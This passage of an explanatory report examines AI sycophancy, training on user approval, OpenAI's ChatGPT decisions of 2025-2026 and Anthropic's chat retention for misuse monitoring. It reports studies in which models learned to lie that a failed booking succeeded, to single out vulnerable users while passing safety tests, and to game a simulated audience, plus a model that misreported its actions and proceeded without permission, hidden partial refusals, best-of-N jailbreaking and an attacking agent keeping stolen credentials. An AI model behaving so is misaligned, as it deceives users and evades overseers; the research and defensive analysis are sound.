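OpenAI's model did best, though it eventually gave way on most of the factual claims. Claude Sonnet 5 also served as the judge, which could have biased its own results. The test measured how much sycophancy remains, but it did not include GPT-4o, so it can't show how much sycophancy has declined. Few users would argue for 25 turns, but people with delusions sometimes talk to a chatbot for hours.

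Results depend heavily on the method. In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026), OpenAI's models reversed their position on only about 12% of topics, compared with 40% for models from the French company Mistral, and more capable models generally reversed less often. But most researchers test models through the interface for software developers, as Tang and colleagues did. When Klem and Peters sent the same prompts to four companies' consumer apps, the apps were generally more likely to withhold warranted criticism. Published tests may therefore understate how much sycophancy ordinary users encounter. Some users say that ChatGPT flatters them as much as ever, although a reporter's five informal tests for TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* suggested otherwise.

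OpenAI has kept training on user reactions. GPT-5 launched with a router that decides which of several models should answer a message. The company continuously trained the router on signals such as which replies people preferred and when they switched models. Schechner and colleagues reported that in December 2025, Altman asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals".

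## Experiments that train models to win over an audience

OpenAI changed several things at once in its April 2025 update, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the flattery came from training on users' ratings. In an experiment, researchers can train a model on an audience's approval alone and compare its behavior before and after. They usually simulate the audience with another model, because collecting people's reactions to harmful replies over many rounds of training would be expensive and sometimes unethical.

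### Pitches, speeches and posts for a simulated audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to compete for customers, votes and likes. The title is their name for competitive success that comes with less honest or less safe behavior. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the source text.

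The training had three steps:

1. The model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or article.
2. GPT-4o-mini played 20 audience members, each with a short biography. One of them was Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each commented on both messages and picked one.
3. The model trained on the message that most of the audience had picked. In a variant called text feedback, it also learned to predict the audience's comments.

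El and Zou then had the trained and untrained models write about new products, candidates and articles, and the simulated audience chose between their messages. GPT-4o checked the messages for misbehavior. It counted a post or speech as disinformation if any number in the text was missing from the source, such as a death toll of 80 when the article reported at least 78, but it did not count false claims without numbers.

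The best-known results come in pairs. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%, vote share by 4.9% and disinformation by 22.3%, and engagement by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%. The first figure in each pair is the number of percentage points by which the trained model beat an even 50% in contests with its untrained version, so "6.3%" means that it won 56.3% of them. The second figure is a relative increase, usually from a low starting rate. This table gives the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged:

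| Behavior | Model | Before training | Trained on winning messages | Trained with text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Election disinformation | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Populist campaign language | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
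| Social media disinformation | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |

The rise in deceptive pitches is about 3 per 1,000, compared with 13 for election disinformation and 31 for Qwen's social media posts. The sales figure is especially uncertain because the entire 14% rise comes from one of GPT-4o's three scoring runs. In the other two, Llama's rate was 2.54% both before training and after text feedback.

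Two of the three pairs also mix results from different experiments. The 6.3% gain in sales came from training Llama on winning messages, but the 14.0% rise in deception came from text feedback. The election pair combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation. Only the social media pair describes a single trained model, and Llama's disinformation decreased on that task.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again won more than half of their contests on every task, but misbehavior rose in only 13 of 20 comparisons, compared with 18 of 20 with the first audience. Populist language and deceptive pitches still increased. Election disinformation stayed about the same on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. After training on winning messages, Llama's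 posts won 55.1% of their contests, while their disinformation rate dropped from 5.86% to 4.39%.

The flagged messages cannot explain most of the extra wins either. With text feedback and the first audience, Llama won 55.9% of its sales contests, and GPT-4o flagged 2.6% of Llama's pitches. If every flagged pitch won, and an honest replacement would have won half the time, the flagged pitches would account for only 1.3 of the 5.9 points gained. The same calculation for Qwen's posts gives at most 2.4 of 7.5 points. A company that discarded the flagged messages could therefore keep most of the benefit, although exaggeration that GPT-4o didn't flag may have contributed to the wins.

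### How training can single out vulnerable users

An earlier experiment more closely resembles a chatbot company training on its own users' ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. In each round, they collected conversations with the latest version and trained it toward the best-rated replies and away from the worst-rated ones.

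The experiments used situations in which a bad reply could earn a good rating. In one, a user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Simulated users disliked hearing about the error and could not see the tool, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users tempted by drugs or violence rewarded replies that encouraged them, so the model learned to encourage them. These behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training, although the original model had been through safety training and rarely behaved this way.

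Not everyone who seeks help with an addiction wants encouragement to relapse, so Williams and colleagues made most of the simulated users reward sound advice. Even when only 2% rewarded harmful replies, the model learned to recognize those users from their backgrounds and encourage them to relapse, while giving the others sound advice.

An example with invented numbers shows why such a small group can matter. Suppose a reply earns 1 when the user likes it and 0 otherwise. Giving everyone sound advice earns 0.98 on average, and giving everyone harmful encouragement earns 0.02. A model that gives each group what it likes earns 1, so training favors it. But that is only 0.02 more than sound advice for everyone earns, so an A/B test might show a slight improvement and no sign of harm.

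Standard safety tests can also miss the harmful behavior. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no differently from the original model on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Those tests did not include the cues that triggered the harmful replies.

A model can treat users differently only if it has some information about them. Chatbots with memory have plenty, but a model usually has none about the paid annotator who will judge its reply. Meta's use of annotators for its character chatbots therefore offers some protection against this kind of targeting, but not against tricks that work on most people. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and others in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real annotators about factual and coding questions.

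### Fixes that moved the problem

Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent the harm by adding examples from publicly available safety datasets to the training data. This had little effect on the therapy conversations, even when those examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on publicly available safety tests, so a developer that relied on those tests could have concluded that the fix had worked.

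The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This helped in several settings, but the model could still learn harmful behavior from borderline cases that passed the filter. In the booking task, the model stopped lying about the ticket and began to discourage the trip, for instance by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Training against the harmful replies instead of just removing them was not clearly better.

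OpenAI later used sycophancy scores in training GPT-5, which resembles that last method, but the scores targeted a fault the company already knew how to recognize. A test for flattery would probably not flag the polite question about the weather.

### Whether people prefer flattery

These experiments are based on the assumption that people reward replies that are bad for them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested this with 2,405 participants in three experiments. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight turns. One version of the chatbot endorsed their actions and the other disapproved. People who received the endorsement rated the replies about 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use the chatbot again for similar questions. They were also less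 willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

Those figures compare approval with disapproval, and many people would dislike a chatbot that always takes the other side. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, added a neutral version that offered several perspectives. They had 500 people talk to unlabeled agreeable, neutral and challenging chatbots, then choose one to continue with. The agreeable one received 54.6% of the choices, compared with a third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging one more often cited objective advice.

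The preference persisted in a three-week experiment with 1,364 people. Ibrahim and colleagues found that participants consistently rated conversations with the agreeable chatbot as more helpful. By the end, its users were less satisfied with their real social interactions than users of the neutral version (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The researchers scheduled the conversations, so the experiment could not measure how often people would have returned on their own initiative.

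However, more flattery does not always improve ratings. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared GPT-5.4-mini's default behavior with versions instructed to be candid, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. When a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer, the candid version ended up correct 81.9% of the time, the default 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

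In a separate experiment, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the four versions. On five-point scales, they rated the candid version 0.78 points lower than the default for respect and 0.64 points lower for satisfaction. The two sycophantic versions were rated no higher than the default, which already agreed with users often. A developer would thus lose users' approval by making this model more candid but gain little by making it more flattering.

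The incentive to avoid candor also depends on what a company measures. Participants rated the candid version lower but exchanged about as many messages with it as with the others, so a company that trained on ratings would have had a reason to avoid candor, while one that counted messages would not. Naveed and Fain caution that their instructions changed the model's tone along with its readiness to disagree, so a warmer candid version might have scored better. The study's 200 participants were also too few to rule out a small preference for extra flattery, which OpenAI did find in its much larger A/B tests.

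### How people rate refusals

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, 480 people imagined having either a harmless or a malicious reason for a question and then rated a reply. They preferred a full answer to every kind of refusal, even when their assigned reason was malicious.

Partial answers, which gave vague, general information without mentioning that the model was holding anything back, drew the least negative reaction of any kind of refusal, less than half that of a flat refusal. Such an answer may keep dangerous details from the user, but it also hides the refusal, so someone with a legitimate question might not realize that the answer is incomplete. Nahar and colleagues found an improvement from 1.23 to 1.91 when infrequent refusals were openly explained, but satisfaction across all replies was still slightly lower than with the version that never refused.

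Existing reward models do not necessarily rate responses the way users do. *Let Them Down Easy!* tested five of them, along with GPT-4o as a judge. They often ranked partial answers last, and several scored flat refusals higher when the request was malicious. If a developer replaced such a reward model with one trained on its users' ratings, training could stop rewarding those refusals.

Developers can also correct the ratings before they train on them. *WildReward* (2026), which builds reward models from real conversations, uses a language model to separate refusals of harmful requests from refusals of harmless ones. A developer could then ignore a user's annoyance at a justified refusal and still learn from complaints about unjustified ones. The method depends on the developer's definition of a harmful request, so it would not stop a developer from loosening its rules.

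### From the laboratory to a company

The simulated customers in *Moloch's Bargain* chose between two pitches and never received the product. A real customer who ordered a silicone phone case and got a plastic one could return it, leave a bad review and avoid the seller. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may know more and punish invented claims. They also tested one set of pitches on people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%). This is close to the simulated result, but these participants didn't receive the products either, so it shows only that the trained model's pitches were more appealing.

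Reputation would restrain some of these behaviors more than others. A traveler with no ticket will discover the chatbot's lie by the time they reach the airport, but someone it talked out of a trip may never suspect anything. Even when users find out, their anger affects training only if the company connects it to the earlier reply, which is much harder than using a thumbs-up given within seconds.

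The simulations leave out the legal penalties that deception could bring. Deceptive marketing is illegal in the United States, and El and Zou based their test for it on the federal ban. AI suppliers also impose limits. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI rejected the election task but accepted the sales and social media tasks. In these tasks, deception benefits the seller or campaign using the model, so a supplier that restricts deception could lose a customer whether or not the supplier trains on that customer's data.

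Neither experiment included a competing reward for honesty like those large developers use. El and Zou's models were told to be truthful, but their training rewarded only the audience's choice. Meta trained its assistant, a real product, on hearts along with a separate safety score. Its safety violations still rose slightly, a much milder result than the simulated therapy conversations produced.

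It is harder to predict what larger models would do. Williams and colleagues found similar harm in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but today's leading chatbots are far more capable. They may be better at following an instruction to be honest, but also at identifying users who will reward them for ignoring it.

The simulations also provided as much feedback as the researchers wanted to pay for, so no one had to attract users. The experiments can show how training on approval weakens safety behavior without anyone deciding to relax a rule, but not whether a company would relax a rule to get more approval data.

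## ChatGPT from August 2025: a safer model under pressure to grow

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o. The new model flattered people less and pushed back more against delusional beliefs. Many users found it cold. One wrote on Reddit, "I literally lost my only friend overnight" (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch*).

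### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. Altman told reporters that "way under" 1% of users had unhealthy relationships with ChatGPT, and that he did not want the company to accidentally exploit people in fragile mental states.

GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in tone as well as in how it handled delusions, and OpenAI had removed the old model without warning, so the protest was not only about safety. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move creative work to another model. But restoring GPT-4o also let the people most attached to it use it again, probably including some whom GPT-5 was supposed to protect.

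OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on February 13, 2026, even though users protested again. The company said only 0.1% of users still chose the model every day (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). That would be about 800,000 of the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had in late 2025. The share was low partly because GPT-4o was no longer the default.

By then OpenAI had other ways to please people who wanted warmth. Since the autumn, users had been able to choose a "candid", "quirky" or "friendly" personality. In January 2026 the company made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, according to its *Model Release Notes*. A friendly model can still decline to endorse a delusion, so these changes did not necessarily make ChatGPT less safe.

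### Safeguards for people in distress and for minors

After GPT-5's release, OpenAI's safety team analyzed a sample of conversations. It found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, and signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%, or about 1.2 million. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. OpenAI's figures cover only users who showed visible signs, not everyone who is vulnerable.

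OpenAI added several protections in the second half of 2025. ChatGPT began suggesting breaks during long sessions, and an October update helped it recognize distress and calm the conversation. OpenAI also announced it would send some conversations with signs of acute distress to its slower reasoning models. OpenAI began searching conversations for discussions of suicide and self-harm, which it had not done in the spring. Parents could receive an alert if their child showed signs of planning self-harm.

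In October 2025, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at a Stanford University laboratory compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o and found GPT-5 safer. Nina Vasan, who directs the laboratory, said that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the condition, while GPT-4o tended to recommend a crisis line. But GPT-5 could not detect harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI had admitted in August that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, and a spokeswoman said the company had since made them more reliable.

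The MIT laboratory that had earlier studied heavy ChatGPT users with OpenAI also found a large improvement in how GPT-5 handled simulated mental health crises. The model still did poorly when people described feeling addicted to chatbots. Good advice on that problem might lead someone to use ChatGPT less, but the laboratory's finding is not evidence that OpenAI left the weakness in on purpose.

In January 2026 OpenAI began introducing age prediction worldwide. The system estimates a user's age from how they use ChatGPT and applies extra restrictions to people it classifies as minors. Altman had promised that ChatGPT would "default to the under-18 experience" when unsure of a user's age, as Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT plans to launch adult mode in early 2026* reported. Some adults then complained that the system had classified them as teenagers, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays 'Adult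 Mode' for ChatGPT*. OpenAI had accepted that it would annoy some adult users, and perhaps lose some use, to protect more minors.

A separate version for teenagers followed on August 18, 2026. It has tighter limits on subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and violence, and it is not allowed to suggest that it has personal feelings for the user. In *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (2026), the journalist Mike Elgan argues that by releasing it, OpenAI admitted it can switch off harmful features and chooses to keep them for adults. This criticism is fair when applied to a chatbot that hints at having feelings, but weaker when applied to limits on violent or sexual subjects, which many adults have good reasons to discuss.

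In October 2026 Common Sense Media nevertheless called the teen version an unacceptable risk and found that it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). A year earlier it had compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o, but a model can do much better than GPT-4o and still be unsuitable for a 13-year-old.

### Code Orange and code red

In October 2025, while the company was adding these protections, Nick Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. Four employees described the message to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. It linked to a memo whose goals included a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year.

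A team that pursued this goal would learn little from it about the people most at risk. If everyone with possible signs of psychosis or mania stopped using ChatGPT, it would lose only 0.07% of its users. These people may use it more often than average and so make up a larger share of daily users, but the loss would probably still be too small to notice against a target of 5%.

OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, said the company looks at whether users return because returning shows they find ChatGPT useful. Most people who return to a product do find it useful, but someone who depends on a chatbot also returns every day. The reminders to take breaks do not conflict with the 5% goal, because a person who stops after an hour and comes back the next morning still counts as a daily user.

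Altman declared a "code red" on December 1, 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3 to wide praise. His memo put improvements to ChatGPT ahead of advertising, shopping and health agents, and a personal assistant called Pulse. Gizmodo's *OpenAI's 'Code Red' Crisis Memo Teases New Model and Ads in ChatGPT* reported that users could expect faster and more reliable answers, more personalization, and a chatbot that could answer a wider range of questions.

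A wider range of questions could mean a more capable model or one that refuses less. As with Meta's characters, only the rate of harmful answers would show which. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that, in response to user feedback, it was also working on "unnecessary refusals" and "overly cautious or preachy responses" (Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February*).

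The memo's call for "better use of user signals" meant relying more on users' one-click feedback, the kind of training data that had helped make GPT-4o so sycophantic. Schechner and colleagues report that Altman thought OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects and could now benefit from the higher engagement. He had some grounds for thinking so, since OpenAI had directly penalized sycophancy when training GPT-5.

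Safety work of this kind makes user data more valuable. A company that can filter flattery out of its user ratings can train on more of them, which gives it a reason to develop the filter. But the company may also become overconfident, because the filter catches only known faults.

### The plan to allow erotica

On October 14, 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. He said OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of concern for people with mental health problems, which made it less useful and enjoyable for many others. He wrote that the company could now safely relax the restrictions in most cases because it had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". When critics objected, he replied that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*).

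OpenAI's figures give this argument some support. If well under 1% of users show signs of serious trouble, a limit on everyone mostly affects people who do not need it. But a company can safely exempt those people only if it can tell which users are vulnerable, and GPT-5 still missed patterns that emerged slowly.

Erotica also differed from overcautious replies about mental health because ChatGPT's earlier refusals to write it had been correct under OpenAI's rules. OpenAI had banned developers from using its models for adult content in 2021, after it stopped working with Replika, an app for creating AI companions. Some Replika users had become so dependent on their companions that they were distraught when the app began to charge for erotic messages. Lifting the ban would have relaxed OpenAI's rules.

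The announcement came in the same month as Code Orange, but no account shows that one led to the other. An outside expert on dating chatbots guessed that the motive was revenue, telling the Associated Press that OpenAI wanted "quick money" because its subscriptions did not earn much (O'Brien, *Dating chatbot expert*, 2025).

OpenAI postponed the feature twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Financial Times, describes several obstacles:

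- Engineers had trouble getting models to write erotica, because earlier training had taught them to avoid it. When they trained on sexual material, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out.
- Advisers warned that users could form unhealthy attachments. One said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".
- Some employees doubted that the project fitted OpenAI's mission.
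- Some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside".

OpenAI's advisory board on well-being had unanimously opposed the plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. The age prediction system also mistook about 12% of minors for adults. With 100 million underage users a week, that error could have given some 12 million of them access to erotica. A stricter cutoff would catch more of these minors but also shut out more adults, the intended customers.

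The investors expected the feature to bring in little money and to cost a lot if it went wrong. They did not oppose growth, but in this case concern for revenue favored caution. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) confirmed that in September 2026 the restrictions on erotica still applied and OpenAI had set no new launch date.

### Lawsuits over deaths and mental health crises

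Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, killed himself in April 2025. He had signed up for ChatGPT to get help with schoolwork and later talked with it about suicide. It sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family and gave him instructions for a noose. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him more than 200 times.

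More suits followed, and in February 2026 a court in San Francisco coordinated 12 of them, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The motion for coordination covered eight cases, including five wrongful death claims. The people who died were aged 16 to 48 (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026).

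Another case, in federal court, alleges that ChatGPT played a role when a man killed his mother and then himself. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the suit or to pause it until the state courts had dealt with related claims, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported. He did not rule on whether OpenAI was at fault, but the company now has to defend itself in both state and federal court.

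The mother's death would barely register in ChatGPT's usage figures, but liability could make the company bear some of the cost.

State governments have also sued OpenAI, starting with Florida in June 2026. The attorneys general of eight other states followed on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, suggest that Meta's August settlement over teenagers' use of social media may have encouraged these eight. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful. They cite sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulated users to raise engagement. A company could respond to such accusations by making its product safer, or merely by promising less about its safety.

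The same week, the advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced further private suits, including one over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib. His family alleges that ChatGPT drew him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering.

None of these filings proves that ChatGPT caused the harm. But the lawsuits were expensive enough that OpenAI listed them among the top risks to its business in a document for investors in March 2026, the week it shelved the erotica plan. Several states had also passed or proposed laws requiring age checks for adult material, which made errors in age prediction riskier.

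### Growth without erotica

ChatGPT kept growing after OpenAI dropped the plan. It had 1.2 billion weekly users by November 2026, about 50% more than a year earlier, and had gained 200 million in two months (ClawBeat, *OpenAI*, 2026).

ChatGPT's rivals grew faster. Google announced in August that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, about 10 weeks after ChatGPT reached that number. Monthly counts include people who open an app only once a month, so they can't be compared directly with ChatGPT's weekly figure. According to data from the analytics company Similarweb, cited in *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半* (林, 2026), ChatGPT had 55.7% of visits to AI chatbot websites in October 2026, Gemini 24.2% and Anthropic's Claude 11.5%. Gemini's share was 13.6% a year earlier and peaked at about 27.8% in May. These figures leave out mobile apps, where ChatGPT's share had fallen to 46.4% by the end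 of May, according to the research company Sensor Tower.

OpenAI thus collected more conversations than ever while it lost market share. Fear of losing customers to Google explains its alarm much better than fear of a shortage of training data, which the growth in users should have eased.

Despite competition, OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, a month before it was due. According to a Wall Street Journal report described in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), the model had become less honest about what it had done and more likely to proceed with tasks without asking permission. After the sycophantic update of April 2025, OpenAI had promised to treat deception as a reason to block a launch, and it publicly kept that promise here. The decision probably hurt OpenAI less than banning something users want would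 have, since people who give an AI agent access to their computers also dislike being deceived by it.

### Which documents mention data

The published accounts of OpenAI's decisions differ in what they give as the reason:

| Document | Users or engagement | Revenue | User data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Orange message and memo, October 2025 | 5% more daily users | No mention reported | No mention reported |
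| Code red memo, December 2025 | A better ChatGPT, to hold off Google | Advertising work delayed | "Better use of user signals" |
| Essay by OpenAI's finance chief, January 2026 | Wider adoption | Pays for more computing power | No mention |
| Investors' objections to erotica, March 2026 | No mention reported | Small gain, large risk to reputation | No mention reported |
| State lawsuits, October 2026 | Alleged manipulation to raise engagement | No mention reported | Alleged collection of children's data without proper consent |

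In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), Sarah Friar describes the same revenue-driven flywheel as her colleague Chris Lehane, and it doesn't involve user data. An essay about the company's finances would naturally stress money, but if she thought OpenAI's conversations gave it an advantage, the essay was also a good place to tell investors.

Only the code red memo presents data as a way to improve the product. In it, Altman asked staff to make ChatGPT more popular by making better use of the signals OpenAI already had, not by collecting more. Training on those signals could weaken safety behavior by accident, but the memo offers little evidence that OpenAI loosened its limits to obtain more data. Reporters have published only parts of both internal memos, however, and the rest could mention other motives.

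In the lawsuits, the states object on grounds of consent to how OpenAI obtained children's data. They do not claim that the safeguards were weak because OpenAI wanted that data.

Advertising will make it harder to tell why OpenAI relaxes a restriction. OpenAI has begun to show ads to some users in the United States, though not to those on its Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans. PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay* reports that the company promises not to place ads near conversations about health, mental health or politics and "does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". If OpenAI keeps the first promise, it will earn no ad revenue from a conversation with someone in crisis. It reported that early ads had no effect on its measures of users' trust, and planned to expand them to Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Free users who once cost more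 to serve than they brought in may become profitable. If OpenAI then relaxes a restriction to keep them, its motive could be the ad revenue as much as their data.

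## Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms: keeping chats for training and for monitoring

On August 28, 2025, Anthropic told consumer users of its chatbot Claude that it would train models on their chats and coding sessions unless they opted out. It would keep those chats for five years instead of 30 days. Anthropic openly asked for more user data, a motive that published accounts of OpenAI's decisions rarely mention. It also said the data would help it detect misuse, so in this case wanting more data could strengthen safety behavior.

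### The consent screen

The new terms applied to people on the Free, Pro and Max plans, including when they used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. According to Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, the terms did not apply to business, government or education customers, or to anyone using Claude through the API, the interface for software developers.

New users chose their training setting when they signed up, while existing users saw a pop-up window. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent*, the window had a prominent black "Accept" button and a small switch for training that was already on, so someone who clicked the button without reading the text also agreed to training. The Decoder calls this a dark pattern, or manipulative design. Anthropic extended the deadline for choosing from September 28 to October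 8, after which people had to choose before they could continue using Claude.

Anthropic described the change as giving users a choice. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, calls it a move from opt-in to opt-out, because Anthropic had previously trained on chats only if users turned the setting on. Both descriptions are accurate, but the default probably matters a lot. In the study of US search users, about a third stayed with their search engine without thinking about the choice. If Claude's users pay as little attention to their settings, Anthropic will collect many chats from people who never made a deliberate choice.

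Anthropic trains only on new or resumed chats, and users can keep a chat out of future training by deleting it. Wheeler notes that even when users opt out, Anthropic may still process chats flagged for safety review and any that users report through its feedback tools. It keeps that feedback for five years.

### Why Anthropic wanted the chats

Anthropic gave two main reasons. It said training on chats would make future models better at coding, analysis and reasoning, a simple example of the data flywheel. It said this training would also make its systems for detecting harmful content more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations. Anthropic did not say how large it expected either benefit to be.

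The second benefit could be substantial because misuse is rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of every million chats are harmful, and that a *classifier*, a model that sorts content into categories, catches 90 of them but also flags 1% of the harmless chats. Reviewers would get about 10,000 false alarms and 90 real cases. If training on real chats cut the error rate on harmless ones to 0.1%, the false alarms would fall to about 1,000. In this way, user data can make monitoring cheaper and less annoying to ordinary users.

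Neither improvement clearly requires five years of storage. Anthropic already kept consumer chats for 30 days, and still does for people who opt out, so it could look for misuse without the new terms. When it later set a storage period for safety alone, it again chose 30 days. This suggests that the longer period mainly helps Anthropic develop models and classifiers, not find current attacks. If use is steady, five years of storage will eventually give Anthropic about 60 times as many chats as 30 days would.

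Old chats are a poor guide to how people react to a new model, but they still show what people ask for, as Cursor's archive did. Anthropic could also use them to test whether a new classifier would have caught past misuse.

### How monitoring uses stored chats

Some monitoring doesn't require stored chats. A live classifier can check a message as it arrives and block the reply. Anthropic also compares uploaded files with databases of known child sexual abuse images, and uses a classifier to look for images not yet in those databases. Both methods can work on a single upload. Anthropic lists 12,614 reports from the first method and 2,018 from the second in the first half of 2026.

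Other misuse can be detected only by looking at several requests together. Aleah Houze of OpenAI gave an example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Someone might ask about weaknesses in a company's software, then, in a later conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each question could come from a security professional, but together they may suggest a planned attack.

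Attackers can also retry the same request. In *best-of-N jailbreaking*, they send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. If each variation has probability *q* of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *N* succeeds is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*.

With *q* at 0.5%, the chance that at least one of 500 attempts succeeds is about 92%. A classifier that checks each attempt separately may miss the pattern, but 500 near-copies from one account are easy to spot in a log.

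Combining weak evidence from many requests can help detect attackers even when the requests are all different. Suppose a classifier gives ordinary requests an average suspicion score of 0 and an attacker's requests an average of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. If the company flags single requests that score above 3, it flags about 0.1% of ordinary requests and 0.6% of the attacker's. If it instead averages the scores of 50 independent requests from each account, it can keep the false alarm rate at 0.1% of accounts and catch about 70% of attackers.

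Companies also link records from different accounts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread across sessions and accounts, and that thieves sometimes use credentials stolen from business customers. One operation Anthropic discovered targeted roughly 50 organizations. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that an AI agent delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

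Investigators then study these cases to improve the live checks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, fraud, biological misuse and *distillation*, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has a commercial reason to look for distillation, because it lets competitors copy some of Claude's abilities.

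A company that already stores chats for training can monitor them more cheaply, because it has the records and its users have accepted the storage. But it still has to pay for the monitoring itself, so having the archive does not guarantee that it will search the chats for misuse. OpenAI checks all traffic in which GPT-6 Astra uses tools for customers, looking for cases where the model acts against its instructions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says this has a "significant compute cost".

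### What zero-retention contracts remove

Many businesses don't want an AI company to keep their conversations. Some have *zero data retention* contracts, under which the developer discards prompts and replies after processing them. Anthropic makes exceptions where it must comply with the law or combat misuse, and it keeps the results of its safety classifiers.

Anthropic can still use those results to detect some patterns. If they include a suspicion score for every request, Anthropic could average the scores as in the example above without storing any prompts. But scores help little when each request looks innocent. Without the text, investigators cannot see that two harmless questions are harmful in combination, check whether an alert was a mistake, or run an improved classifier on old traffic.

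A zero-retention contract also prevents the developer from training on the text, though the developer had already agreed not to do so for most business customers. The developer's only gain from giving up monitoring ability is the customer's payment.

### The 30-day rule for Anthropic's strongest models

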